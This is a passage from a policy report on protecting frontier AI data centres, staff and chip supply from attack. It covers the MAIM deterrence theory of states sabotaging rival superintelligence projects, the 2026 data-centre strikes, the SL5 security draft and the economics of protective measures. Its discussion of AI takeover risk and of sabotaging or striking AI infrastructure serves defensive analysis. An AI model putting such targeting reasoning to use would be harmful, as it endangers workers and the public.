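or one every six years. The industry's figure gives about 2.5 a year, though if only 3% do any harm, a harmful one comes along every 13 years. Neither is a forecast. Substations are often unstaffed, which makes them easier to attack, but hardly anyone hates them.

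Government threat bulletins are more current, but they describe dangers without counting them, so analysts can't use them to estimate how often attacks happen. Guards can still reasonably act on them. In June 2025, for example, the US Department of Homeland Security warned of a heightened threat because of the conflict with Iran, including low-level cyberattacks by sympathisers.

Direct evidence is too sparse to help much. If 2026 saw one targeted attack on the home of a frontier lab's chief executive, the true rate could, at 95% confidence, be anywhere from one every 40 years to more than five a year. The calculation also assumes a constant rate and independent attacks, but attackers read the news, copy one another and change targets when defences improve. Yandex's data centres had no publicly known drone strikes as of 7 October 2026 and three by 11 October.

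### The argument of "Superintelligence Strategy"

Past cases are even less useful for judging an attack that no state has had a reason to make before. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predict that rival powers will threaten to disable one another's most advanced AI projects, and that this threat could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

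1. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, might be able to dominate all its rivals. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rivals can't rely on promises, so they will see such a project as a threat to their survival.
3. They can do something about it, because frontier training needs enormous data centres, scarce chips and companies that are easy to spy on.
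4. They will begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. They might even attack things unrelated to AI.
5. Each government can foresee this, so none dares to race ahead alone.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that hardening would not protect a lab racing to stay ahead. They say frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and that closing every weakness would take so much time and effort that the lab would fall behind. They also warn that rivals might see heavy hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance.

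The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, the rival instead acts before the project is finished. A victim that doesn't know who sabotaged its cluster has still lost the training run, so Hendrycks and Khoja say the deterrent doesn't depend on identifying the attacker.

Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that the theory makes both a prediction and a recommendation. States might sabotage one another whether or not anyone thinks it wise, and a reader can accept that prediction and still want to prevent the sabotage.

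### Can a rival see what is happening, and where is the line?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states can't see rival AI projects well enough for deterrence to be stable. Photographs of a data centre taken from outside don't show what its chips are computing.

A simple example shows how dangerous this could be. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. Its enemy's spies would detect a real case 90% of the time, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when nothing is happening. The chance that an alarm is real is

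(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.16

so a government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about five times out of six. The numbers are invented, but any rare event creates this problem unless false alarms are rarer still.

Inspections would help, but *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to frontier AI, finds that the way states are supposed to get them is circular. States would demand inspections by threatening to sabotage a rival that crossed a line, but without inspections they can't tell whether a rival has crossed it.

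The line that would trigger sabotage is also unclear. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack with nuclear weapons is an obvious trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a "recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. MIRI replies that a lab could approach this in small steps, none big enough to justify an attack. For instance, Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and no government is known to have treated that as a reason for sabotage.

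Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to react. They also think a vague line can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. If talks fail, a state can use a small act of sabotage to signal that the other side has gone too far. They say poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals.

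Vague threats do sometimes work. But nuclear weapons make people cautious partly because everyone knows what they do, while governments disagree about whether superintelligence is possible. MAIM did not create the visibility problem, but a leader with an uncertain intelligence report still has to decide whether to attack.

### Would sabotage stop anything?

MIRI thinks sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Engineers can go back to an earlier checkpoint, and attackers would struggle to reach enough hardware when different organisations run different machines. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese players routinely sabotaged each other, and both sides' AI kept advancing, but more slowly. MIRI admits these games are a small sample.

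Mazarr takes the doubt further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He and two RAND colleagues argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that better algorithms and distributed training methods may eventually make very large data centres unnecessary.

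Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to back down would reveal its intentions. Delaney notes that computing is still highly centralised, so it is relatively easy to damage.

Both sides have a point, because an attack can do serious damage to one lab but much less to the country as a whole. By Epoch AI's estimates, losing New Carlisle at the end of 2025 could have halved Anthropic's computing power but would have removed less than 6% of the United States' total. A rival might need to disable only a few campuses to stop one leading lab, but stopping the whole country would mean fighting a war, with attacks on dozens of sites belonging to different companies.

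### Escalation between nuclear powers

Mazarr and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and misreads what it sees. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think good cybersecurity could also be dangerous, because if labs become very hard to sabotage quietly, a state that has threatened to stop a project must either fire missiles or back down.

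*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* uses a formula to explain why nuclear deterrence is sturdier. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of trying. A first strike pays only if victory is worth more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, victory has to be worth about 12 when the strike works 90% of the time, but 910 when it works 10% of the time. Nuclear powers keep *π* low by hiding submarines and moving missiles. In a race for AGI, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, the paper assumes that the winner dominates so completely that the loser can't retaliate. Under MAIM, a rival would disable the project before anyone wins, which again depends on the rival noticing in time.

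Hendrycks and Khoja say that governments will be tempted to attack anyway, and that an agreed ladder of small steps, regular talks and inspections would give them alternatives to war. They also propose that states build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. These measures would probably help if both governments adopted them. But governments that trusted each other enough to agree on such a ladder might be able to agree on limits without the threats.

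In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop apparently harmless research. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

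In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the American think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes writes that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first, Washington should consider extreme actions, including preventive strikes on Chinese data centres. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an automated summary, reports that many critics called the idea reckless. The headline slightly overstates the proposal, since Stokes raises strikes as an option for one scenario, but Chinese officials may give that distinction little weight if they read the report.

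Mazarr doubts the premise behind all of this, that one side could suddenly have to choose between attacking and losing everything. He expects superintelligence to come through many small advances, at different times in different fields. If he is right, there is much less reason to strike, though he accepts that a false belief in a sudden breakthrough could still prompt leaders to attack.

Delaney puts rough numbers on the prediction, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if it did, a 60% chance that Washington would back down. Then

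0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.25

or about one in four. If each guess were ten percentage points lower the result would be 15%, and if each were ten points higher it would be 39%. The figure is also easy to misread as the chance of an attack. An attack that Washington answers by escalating isn't part of the 25%, and the first two guesses alone put the chance of serious Chinese interference at 42%.

### What the theory means for each asset

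MAIM is mainly about clusters, because a rival that wants to stop a training run has to reach the machines or the code running on them. But it could also put fabs and staff at risk. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at advanced chipmaking or the concentration of chips in data centres, because both are easier to monitor, and fabs could then become targets of the same threats. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions includes killing leading researchers, which he thinks is less likely than covert sabotage but more likely than missile strikes. This is one analyst's ranking, but researchers would be in serious danger even if very little of what he describes happened.

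Barnett and Scher (2025) observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the theory also requires labs to be secure enough to keep out non-state thieves but weak enough for rival states to spy on and sabotage. On RAND's scale, that means meeting SL3 but stopping short of SL5, the top level. Delaney lists avoiding SL5 as a possible policy for people who prefer MAIM to an American race. This would be very hard to do in practice, because a weakness left open for Chinese intelligence may also let in a criminal gang.

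Some RAND researchers recommend the opposite. Mazarr would disperse, conceal and harden AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to disable it in a single attack, and would have both governments promise not to try. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. Hendrycks and Khoja would worry that a hardened project looks like a bid for dominance. But guarding an employee's home or keeping an arsonist out of a substation hardly changes what a rival state could do, so most protection against violence is compatible with either view.

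### Do the strikes of 2026 support the theory?

Kutuzov, writing for investors, contrasted Iran's March strikes with the expectation that physical attacks on data centres were unlikely. But that expectation was about attacks to stop a superintelligence project, and there is no good evidence that Iran, Russia or Ukraine had that aim. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from a British defence institute, says the strikes fitted Iran's wish to hurt America's Gulf allies, use up their air defences and impose economic costs. A doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech thinks Iran may simply have been punishing the Emirates for their ties with the United States.

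Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, gives the interpretation closest to MAIM. He thinks Iran wanted to create hesitation about the Emirates' plans for AI infrastructure, and that it failed. Iran also threatened the Stargate campus there but didn't carry out the threat, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Even if Soliman is right, Iran was using an AI project to put pressure on a neighbour, which it could do without fearing the finished model's capabilities.

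Delaney described physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects as far outside the accepted rules of international conduct. The 2026 strikes on commercial data centres weaken that objection, because such attacks are no longer unthinkable. But the countries involved were already at war, and a Chinese strike on Indiana in peacetime would still be a very different decision.

Russia struck Kyiv's data centres even though its own large data centres were within range of Ukrainian drones. Deterrence had already failed between the two countries, so this is weak evidence about the United States and China at peace, but it suggests that threatening an enemy's data centres may do little to deter it once a war has begun.

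The strikes also give a rough idea of how much delay physical attacks cause. Ukraine hit several Yandex sites, but nobody outside the company has shown that its training machines were out of use for the six months in Delaney's definition.

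## Where should protective effort go?

The most exposed asset isn't always the best place to spend money on protection, because some large dangers are almost impossible for the defender to reduce, while some smaller ones are cheap to cut in half. For example, a lab can do very little about a war over Taiwan, however badly it would suffer from one, but it can store a copy of its training run at a distant site for less than one engineer's salary.

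### Loss avoided per unit spent

What matters for spending is how much harm a measure prevents. As before, *A* is the number of attempts to expect in a year and *C* is the average loss when one succeeds. Let *V*₀ be the chance that an attempt succeeds today and *V*₁ the chance after the defender adds a measure. Then

annual loss avoided = *A* × (*V*₀ − *V*₁) × *C*

Dividing this by the yearly cost of the measure gives the loss avoided per unit spent.

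Suppose a company owns a warehouse and a workshop. Thieves try the warehouse ten times a year, succeed half the time and take goods worth 20, so the expected loss is 100 a year. Extra guards would cost 10 and remove 5% of that loss, by lowering the thieves' chance of success from 50% to 47.5%:

10 × 0.025 × 20 = 5

or 0.5 per unit spent. Someone tries to break into the workshop only once every ten years, also with a 50% chance of success, and a break-in there costs 200. The expected loss is 10 a year. A better lock would cost 1 and remove 60% of it, by lowering the chance to 20%:

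0.1 × 0.3 × 200 = 6

or 6 per unit spent. The warehouse is a hundred times as exposed and has ten times the expected loss, but money spent on the lock does twelve times as much good. The guards even cost more than they save.

The company won't keep getting that rate of return as it buys more locks, because a second lock on the same door will prevent far fewer break-ins than the first. It has to recalculate the return after each purchase.

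For AI sites nobody knows *A*, but a defender can turn the question round and ask how rare attacks would have to be before a measure stopped paying for itself. The lock breaks even at

1 / (0.3 × 200) = 0.017

attempts a year, or one every 60 years. A manager who can't say whether to expect an attempt every five years or every thirty can still buy it with confidence.

Some measures leave the attacker's chance of success unchanged and reduce the damage instead. For those, the fall in *C* takes the place of the fall in *V*:

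annual loss avoided = *A* × *V* × (*C*₀ − *C*₁)

### Attackers who change targets

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, criticised formulas of this kind in a 2008 article in *Risk Analysis*. US agencies were then multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence to decide which infrastructure to protect. Cox objected that an intelligent attacker looks at the defences before choosing a target, so *A* changes when *V* does. He also thought the numbers were too subjective, and that agencies couldn't work out how to divide a budget between assets by scoring each one separately.

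Another of his objections concerns averages. Suppose a site is equally likely to face serious attackers, who try twice a year and succeed 90% of the time, or bored teenagers, who try once every five years and succeed 10% of the time. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of success gives 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 successful attacks a year. The correct figure is

(2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.91

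because the people who try most often are also the most capable. For AI, this is a good reason to do the sums separately for each kind of attacker.

Cox recommended modelling the attacker's response and choosing the defence that leaves him with the least damaging options. This works best when the defender knows what the attacker wants, so it is harder to do for a disturbed stranger than for a state.

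The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found evidence of such responses in 1993. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but other kinds of hostage-taking then increased. Embassies with stronger security suffered fewer attacks, while assassinations of officials outside them increased. If a lab fortifies its office, attackers could similarly turn to its employees' homes.

Displacement is rarely complete, though. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made crime harder in a particular place. They found signs of displacement in about a quarter of their observations, and crime also fell nearby about as often. Most of the offenders were thieves and vandals, who may give up more easily than someone who believes an attack would help save humanity.

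A defender can subtract the harm a measure displaces to other targets from that measure's benefit. The workshop lock prevents 0.03 successful break-ins a year. If 40% of the thieves it stops steal goods worth 150 from another building instead, the displaced loss is 0.03 × 0.4 × 150 = 1.8, and the lock's benefit falls from 6 to 4.2. The lock is still worth well more than it costs, unless the other building is somebody's home. Measures aimed at the attacker, such as noticing early that a person is becoming dangerous, should displace less harm than measures that protect a single target.

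### Staff safety as a duty

The formula gives the wrong answer if a company counts its employees' deaths like any other loss. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at about $13 million when it decides whether a road improvement is worth its cost. Suppose a lab used that figure and had to choose between two equally priced measures. One would certainly save two employees' lives, valued at $26 million. The other would lower the chance of losing a $30 billion campus by one in a thousand, an expected saving of $30 million. A lab following the formula would protect the campus.

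Regulators can defend such values because they spread a small risk over millions of anonymous drivers, who also benefit from cheaper roads. A lab, by contrast, knows who its employees are and puts them at risk by hiring them, while any money it saves on protecting them goes to its shareholders. US law already requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and since July 2024 California has required most employers to have a written plan for preventing violence at work.

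A duty to protect staff means that the lab first sets a minimum level of protection for everyone, then allocates only the rest of the budget by loss avoided. That minimum can't be a round-the-clock guard for every employee. Within the staff budget, the lab can still use the formula to compare measures by the injuries they prevent.

The same duty covers contractors, construction workers and night-shift workers at fabs. Where missile attacks are a real possibility, they need warning, shelter and permission to leave regardless of what happens to the machines.

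### Measures for staff

Threat assessment is probably the best thing to fund first. A small team collects reports of people whose behaviour is worrying, finds out whether they have the means to attack and are preparing to do so, and chooses a response, such as calling the police, seeking a court order or posting a guard for a few weeks. The US Secret Service studied 83 people who had attacked or come close to attacking prominent Americans between 1949 and 1996. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police, but about two-thirds had said or written something that suggested an attack. A team will therefore miss most attackers if it reads only threatening letters. It also needs colleagues, relatives and other companies to pass on what they hear.

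The study couldn't show how many attacks such teams prevent, because nobody can count the people who would otherwise have attacked. The cost is easier to estimate. Ten specialists at $300,000 each, including salary and overheads, would cost a lab of 5,300 people

10 × $300,000 / 5,300 = $566

per employee a year. The whole team would cost about as much as three or four round-the-clock guard posts. It could start work within months and help a junior engineer as readily as a founder.

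Companies can also pay to have employees' home addresses removed from people-search websites. When Consumer Reports tested such services in 2024, the two best removed about two-thirds of the listings within four months, and one of them cost about $20 a year. Others removed hardly any. Nobody has shown that removal prevents attacks, but $20 a year is low enough to justify it even if it prevents very few. Governments can make removal more effective by giving people a legal right to it. New Jersey and then Congress gave judges that right after a gunman killed the son of a federal judge, Esther Salas, at her home in 2020. Legislators could extend it to anyone who has received a credible threat.

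Labs should assign guards and home alarms according to the threat each person faces, not their rank. A researcher whom a stranger has followed needs them more that month than a little-known vice-president does.

### Measures for training clusters

Off-site checkpoints have the clearest return. Suppose a lab keeps ten distant copies of 20 terabytes each and pays $20 per terabyte a month:

10 × 20 × $20 × 12 = $48,000 a year

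In the earlier example of a site destroyed 60 days into a run, a distant copy saved 5.9 million chip-days of work, worth about $283 million at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. If the chance of losing the site in a year were only one in a thousand, the copies would avoid an expected loss of $283,000 a year, almost six times the cost of storing them. The full cost of keeping copies is higher than storage alone, because every place that holds one needs strong security.

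Spare electrical and cooling equipment shortens the wait for repairs. It is expensive to keep in a warehouse, but owners can share it. Since 2006 many American electricity companies have belonged to a programme whose members promise to sell spare transformers to any member that loses its own in a terrorist attack. If ten data-centre owners each had a 2% chance of needing a spare set in a given year, two shared sets would be enough in all but about one year in 1,150, at a fifth of the price of ten. That assumes independent accidents, but an attacker who hit three sites in a month would leave one without a spare.

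Dispersal means spreading capacity over several sites. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, says in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) that storing duplicates in different regions is the cheapest way to protect data. The experience of Amazon's customers in Bahrain supports this. Dispersing the machines costs far more because the owner needs guards at every site, and it may also slow down training runs. A lab that already has several campuses can get part of the benefit for little money by deciding in advance which work it would stop if one of them failed.

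John Bekisz, a vice-president at the security consultancy Guidepost, told Jones that operators already harden their buildings against attack with blast-resistant windows, vehicle barriers and doors that resist forced entry, mainly because of terrorism. Protection against missiles had not been the top priority, which still seems sensible for an inland American site.

Building underground in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice the price of a new surface building, according to Larry Hall, whose firm sells bunkers and who has little reason to exaggerate the price. Putting a 4-million-square-foot campus underground would therefore add about $4 billion, roughly an eighth of the $30 billion that the first gigawatt of the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates is expected to cost. The price alone wouldn't rule it out, although Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that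 underground sites could get rid of their heat easily. Delay may be the bigger objection. Hall expects an underground site to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three on the surface, and opening a cluster a year late would itself cause much of the harm that a lab fears from an attack.

Cheaper defences may close much of the gap. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) estimates that American data centres need at least $2 billion more for cyber and physical defences by 2030, along with $500 billion more for computing. The $2 billion is 0.4% of the computing figure and would pay for about half of the extra cost of one such underground campus. The estimate comes from a think tank and covers the whole country, so an owner can't use it to work out what a particular site needs.

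### What the SL5 draft requires of buildings

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft dated March 2026 and published online in May, is the most detailed plan for protecting a lab against a leading state. Its task force includes engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. They assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

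Its rules for buildings come from American standards for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. All equipment with network access to protected information has to be inside a "Red Zone". The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous soundproof barrier. The rules forbid windows unless a safety code requires them, and then they mustn't open. Shielding keeps in radio signals that an outsider could use to work out what the machines are doing. Each entrance has two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an employee. When an alarm sounds, someone must respond within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets.

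Only people with the highest clearance may enter using their own badge, and even they must have another authorised person present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers' engineers, needs an escort. This should help against the insiders who worry labs most, because a technician under pressure from a foreign government would have to act in front of a witness. The same rules apply to remote offices on the protected network, where researchers would notice them every day.

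The task force lists availability among its aims and lets a lab choose which of the intelligence rules to apply based on whether it fears only theft or also sabotage. But the draft's sections on construction and physical protection don't mention explosions or drones.

The draft also makes dispersal harder. The machines that hold the weights sit in a "Weight Enclave", which must be in one building. If two enclaves exchange more data than a deliberately narrow network link allows, someone has to carry it on encrypted drives. The task force admits this may make training across several sites infeasible and lists the problem as an open question. A courier could still take a daily checkpoint to a distant vault, which would protect a lab's work from a fire even if the lab couldn't continue training elsewhere.

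The task force doubts whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and some monitoring may conflict with California privacy law. The draft allows labs to certify their own buildings, but the task force is unsure how much assurance this provides.

### Gaps in existing standards

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. Its main finding is that the standards work well for ordinary data centres but were not designed for AI training. Most focus on traffic entering and leaving a site, but the heaviest traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips, too fast for the usual inspection tools. The networks used to manage the machines also deserve more protection than the standards give them,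 because one intrusion there can spread across the whole cluster.

The standards also give too little guidance on checkpoints, which are as useful to a thief as to the lab. The think tank recommends treating the places that store them as highly privileged systems. It adds that stopping a cluster to investigate an intruder wastes computing time, so managers will be tempted to keep it running. A lab would benefit from deciding in advance who can order a stop.

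IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, finds that no standard exists specifically for AI data centres. It recommends starting with current best practice and adding protection against leading states later. It also recommends that governments fund research and receive reports of attacks and near misses. OpenAI, for example, did not tell the authorities about a 2023 breach because it judged that the attacker had no connection with a foreign government. The paper's fourth recommendation is to identify which data-centre components come from China and move their production elsewhere.

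The Foundation for American Innovation recommends adding AI-specific rules to an existing American catalogue of security controls, and the SL5 draft does this. The draft begins to fill the gap, but it is voluntary and covers only the highest security level. A smaller company won't find guidance in it on what fence, guard force or backup plan is reasonable for a training cluster. Both organisations also focus mainly on theft and hidden tampering, and their recommendations wouldn't protect an employee on the way home.

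IAPS says that security features are cheaper to design in than to add to a finished building. Companies are building so quickly that an owner who waits for a perfect standard may lose the chance to meet it cheaply. Wider corridors for screening, space for backup cooling and a greater distance from the road cost little if they are planned at the design stage.

### Measures for chip supply

Chipmakers can stockpile materials and spare parts. The 2026 helium shortage suggests that this works for shortages lasting months, at least when other suppliers exist. But liquid helium slowly boils away in its containers, so nobody can store years' worth of it in liquid form.

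Stockpiling finished AI chips is much worse value. If each year's new chips did 30% more work for the same money, a $10 billion stockpile would lose 1 − 1/1.3, or 23%, of its value in a year, which is $2.3 billion, while sitting unused. Labs would do better to install the chips, use them for work that can wait, and agree in advance which of that work to stop in an emergency.

Making chips in several regions protects against an earthquake or a war better than any stockpile could, but it is slow to set up. TSMC's first Arizona fab took three and a half years. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. A chip designer might reasonably pay that premium for part of its supply. Until wafers made in Arizona can be packaged there, though, spending on packaging and memory would probably add more protection than spending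 on another logic fab.

| Measure | Rough cost | Time needed | Evidence that it helps | Main provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment for all staff | About $570 per employee a year | Months | Moderate | Lab, with police |
| Removing home addresses from websites | From about $20 per person a year | Months | Good for removal, none on attacks | Lab, helped by law |
| Round-the-clock guard post | About $0.9 million a year | Days or weeks | Moderate | Lab or site owner |
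| Off-site checkpoints | Tens of thousands of dollars a year, plus security | Weeks | Strong for saving work | Lab |
| Shared spare equipment | A fraction of the price of separate spares | A year or more | Moderate, from the electricity industry | Site owners together |
| Dispersed clusters | Extra guards, slower training | Years | Good for cloud services, weak for training | Lab and site owner |
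| Underground building | Over $2,000 per square foot | Over three years | Little for AI sites | Site owner |
| Air defence | Not public for data centres | Months to years | Mixed, since drones reached three Yandex sites | State |
| Stocks of chipmaking materials | Storage and capital | Months | Moderate | Chipmakers |
| Fabs in several regions | 5% to 20% more per chip | Three years or more | Sound in principle, untested in a war | Chipmakers, with subsidies |

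### Companies and governments

Companies know their own sites and staff, so they should provide guards, checkpoints, threat assessment and spare parts. They will probably buy too little protection, because, as IAPS notes, part of the cost of a breach falls on competitors and national security. For example, a measure that costs 3 and prevents an expected loss of 5 benefits society, but a company that would bear only 2 of that loss is worse off if it pays for the measure. Governments can correct this by requiring the measure, subsidising it or making the company pay for more of the damage. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, also wants national rules to focus on such incentives for operators, while companies write the technical measures into their own policies.

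Air defence is a job for governments. American law generally forbids a private company to shoot down or jam a drone, even over its own land, and few people would want data-centre guards to have missiles. Jesse Marks, whom Jones quotes, compares Gulf data centres with the oil refineries and desalination plants that governments there have long defended. He thinks the practical question is whether data centres will get the same protection or be treated as ordinary commercial property. But interceptors are scarce in a war, and a battery that guards a cluster may leave a hospital with less cover. A government that takes seriously its duty to protect people would defend the hospital first.

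The local police fall between these extremes. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion article in Police1 by a veteran of policing and national security, recommends that companies plan and train with the police chief or sheriff before anything happens. The officers who respond may not know what the building does. They need to know who can authorise emergency access and how the company will share information. A joint exercise costs very little and could save lives, so it should be a much higher priority than robot dogs.

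No lab can guard the public water supply or electricity grid that its cluster relies on. Dave Wulf, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, warns in Bloomberg Government that an attack on either could disable a data centre that other essential services depend on. American Security Project therefore proposes a single authority to coordinate protection of water, power and data infrastructure.

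### Critical-infrastructure status

In the United States, critical infrastructure means systems whose loss would seriously harm security, the economy or public health. The government divides it into 16 sectors, each with a federal agency that shares information and coordinates plans. Data centres don't have their own sector. On 29 April 2026 a House subcommittee considered whether they should, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, said the present framework "does not provide a clear, unified approach to data center security". The framework also leaves unclear which agency is responsible for understanding the risk.

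Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, urged Congress to designate data centres as critical infrastructure (MeriTalk's *Data Centers, Satellites Could Gain Critical Infrastructure Label*). Britain did so in September 2024. The main benefit would be that a company under attack would know which agency to call. But the label doesn't pay for guards, and most data centres have nothing to do with frontier AI. A government that gave equal attention to thousands of them would spread its help thinly. Training clusters and sites that run essential services could have priority within the sector.

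*Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute, argues that data centres should count as national defence assets. That label could bring more public money and protection. It might also help an enemy argue that a commercial site is a military target, although under the laws of war a site's status depends on how it is used. Calling data centres "critical infrastructure" carries less of that risk, because the term also covers hospitals and waterworks.

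Governments can also influence where companies build. In September 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia introduced four bills that would, among other things, require an assessment of national-security effects before data center construction (*Virginia Congressman Suhas Subramanyam Introduces National Data Center Plan*, News India Times, 2026). This assessment would be most useful for very large sites, since requiring it for every small server building would mostly produce paperwork.

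### What insurance can do

Insurance can keep a smaller owner solvent long enough to rebuild, but it can't shorten the wait for new chips or undo an injury. Insurers can also reward good protection with lower premiums, and IAPS thinks a recognised standard would help companies prove that they qualify.

The largest data centres are worth more than the insurance market can cover. According to Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market*, the biggest insurance packages cover up to $8.5 billion for projects worth up to $25 billion. That is about a third of the value of the most expensive projects. Rosanes (2026), in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates*, estimates a smaller gap, with up to half of a very large campus's value possibly uninsured. Either way, the owner would bear much of a major loss and so has a strong reason to prevent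 it.

Insurance for interruptions may also start only after 12 or 24 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, a one-day outage of a 100,000-chip cluster would cost $4.8 million, and the insurer might pay nothing.

Ordinary property policies usually exclude war. In the second month of the Iran war, war cover for Gulf property typically cost 6% to 8% of the property's value, up from well under 1% in peacetime, according to Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*. At 7%, insuring a $30 billion cluster would cost $2.1 billion a year, and insurers might not sell that much cover. Many Gulf businesses had dropped war cover to save money. One Dubai hotel that caught fire early in the war was insured against terrorism and sabotage but not war. The distinction could matter for an AI site too, because a fire set by an arsonist hired by a foreign government might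 lead to years of argument about which policy applies.

High premiums are also a useful sign that a site is dangerous. Világgazdaság's *Ripityára lőhetik a háborús övezetben rejtegetett amerikai adatközpontokat* (2026) cites the insurance broker Howden, which found that the data-centre capacity 10 to 15 km from active conflict zones in 2025 equalled about 60% of the amount recorded over the previous five years. Cheap land and electricity evidently outweighed the danger for some owners. An owner who compares sites with the price of war cover included may find that a safer one with more expensive electricity is the better choice.

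### The UAE's revised plan

The United Arab Emirates may be the first country to redesign a frontier-scale site because of attacks. It had planned a single 5-gigawatt campus with American partners including OpenAI. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported on 11 September 2026 that the project will probably become a network of data centres around the country. The first phase, of 1 gigawatt, is expected to continue with changes to protect it from air attack.

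Officials are considering interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling systems. They may put some buildings underground and the most sensitive data inside mountains. This comes from anonymous sources, and Reuters could not find out how close the plan was to completion or what it would cost. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the details.

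Under the reported changes, the state would provide air defence and the builders would provide stronger walls and backup systems, which is a sensible division of responsibility. Dispersal should limit the loss from any one strike, but perhaps by less than it seems, since a few drones wouldn't have destroyed a ten-square-mile campus anyway. Every site in the Emirates would still be within Iran's range, and interceptors that could have protected one campus would have to cover several. If the sites survived but the war made it too dangerous for anyone to work there, mountains and concrete wouldn't help, but a copy of the weights or a reserve of computing power in a distant country would.
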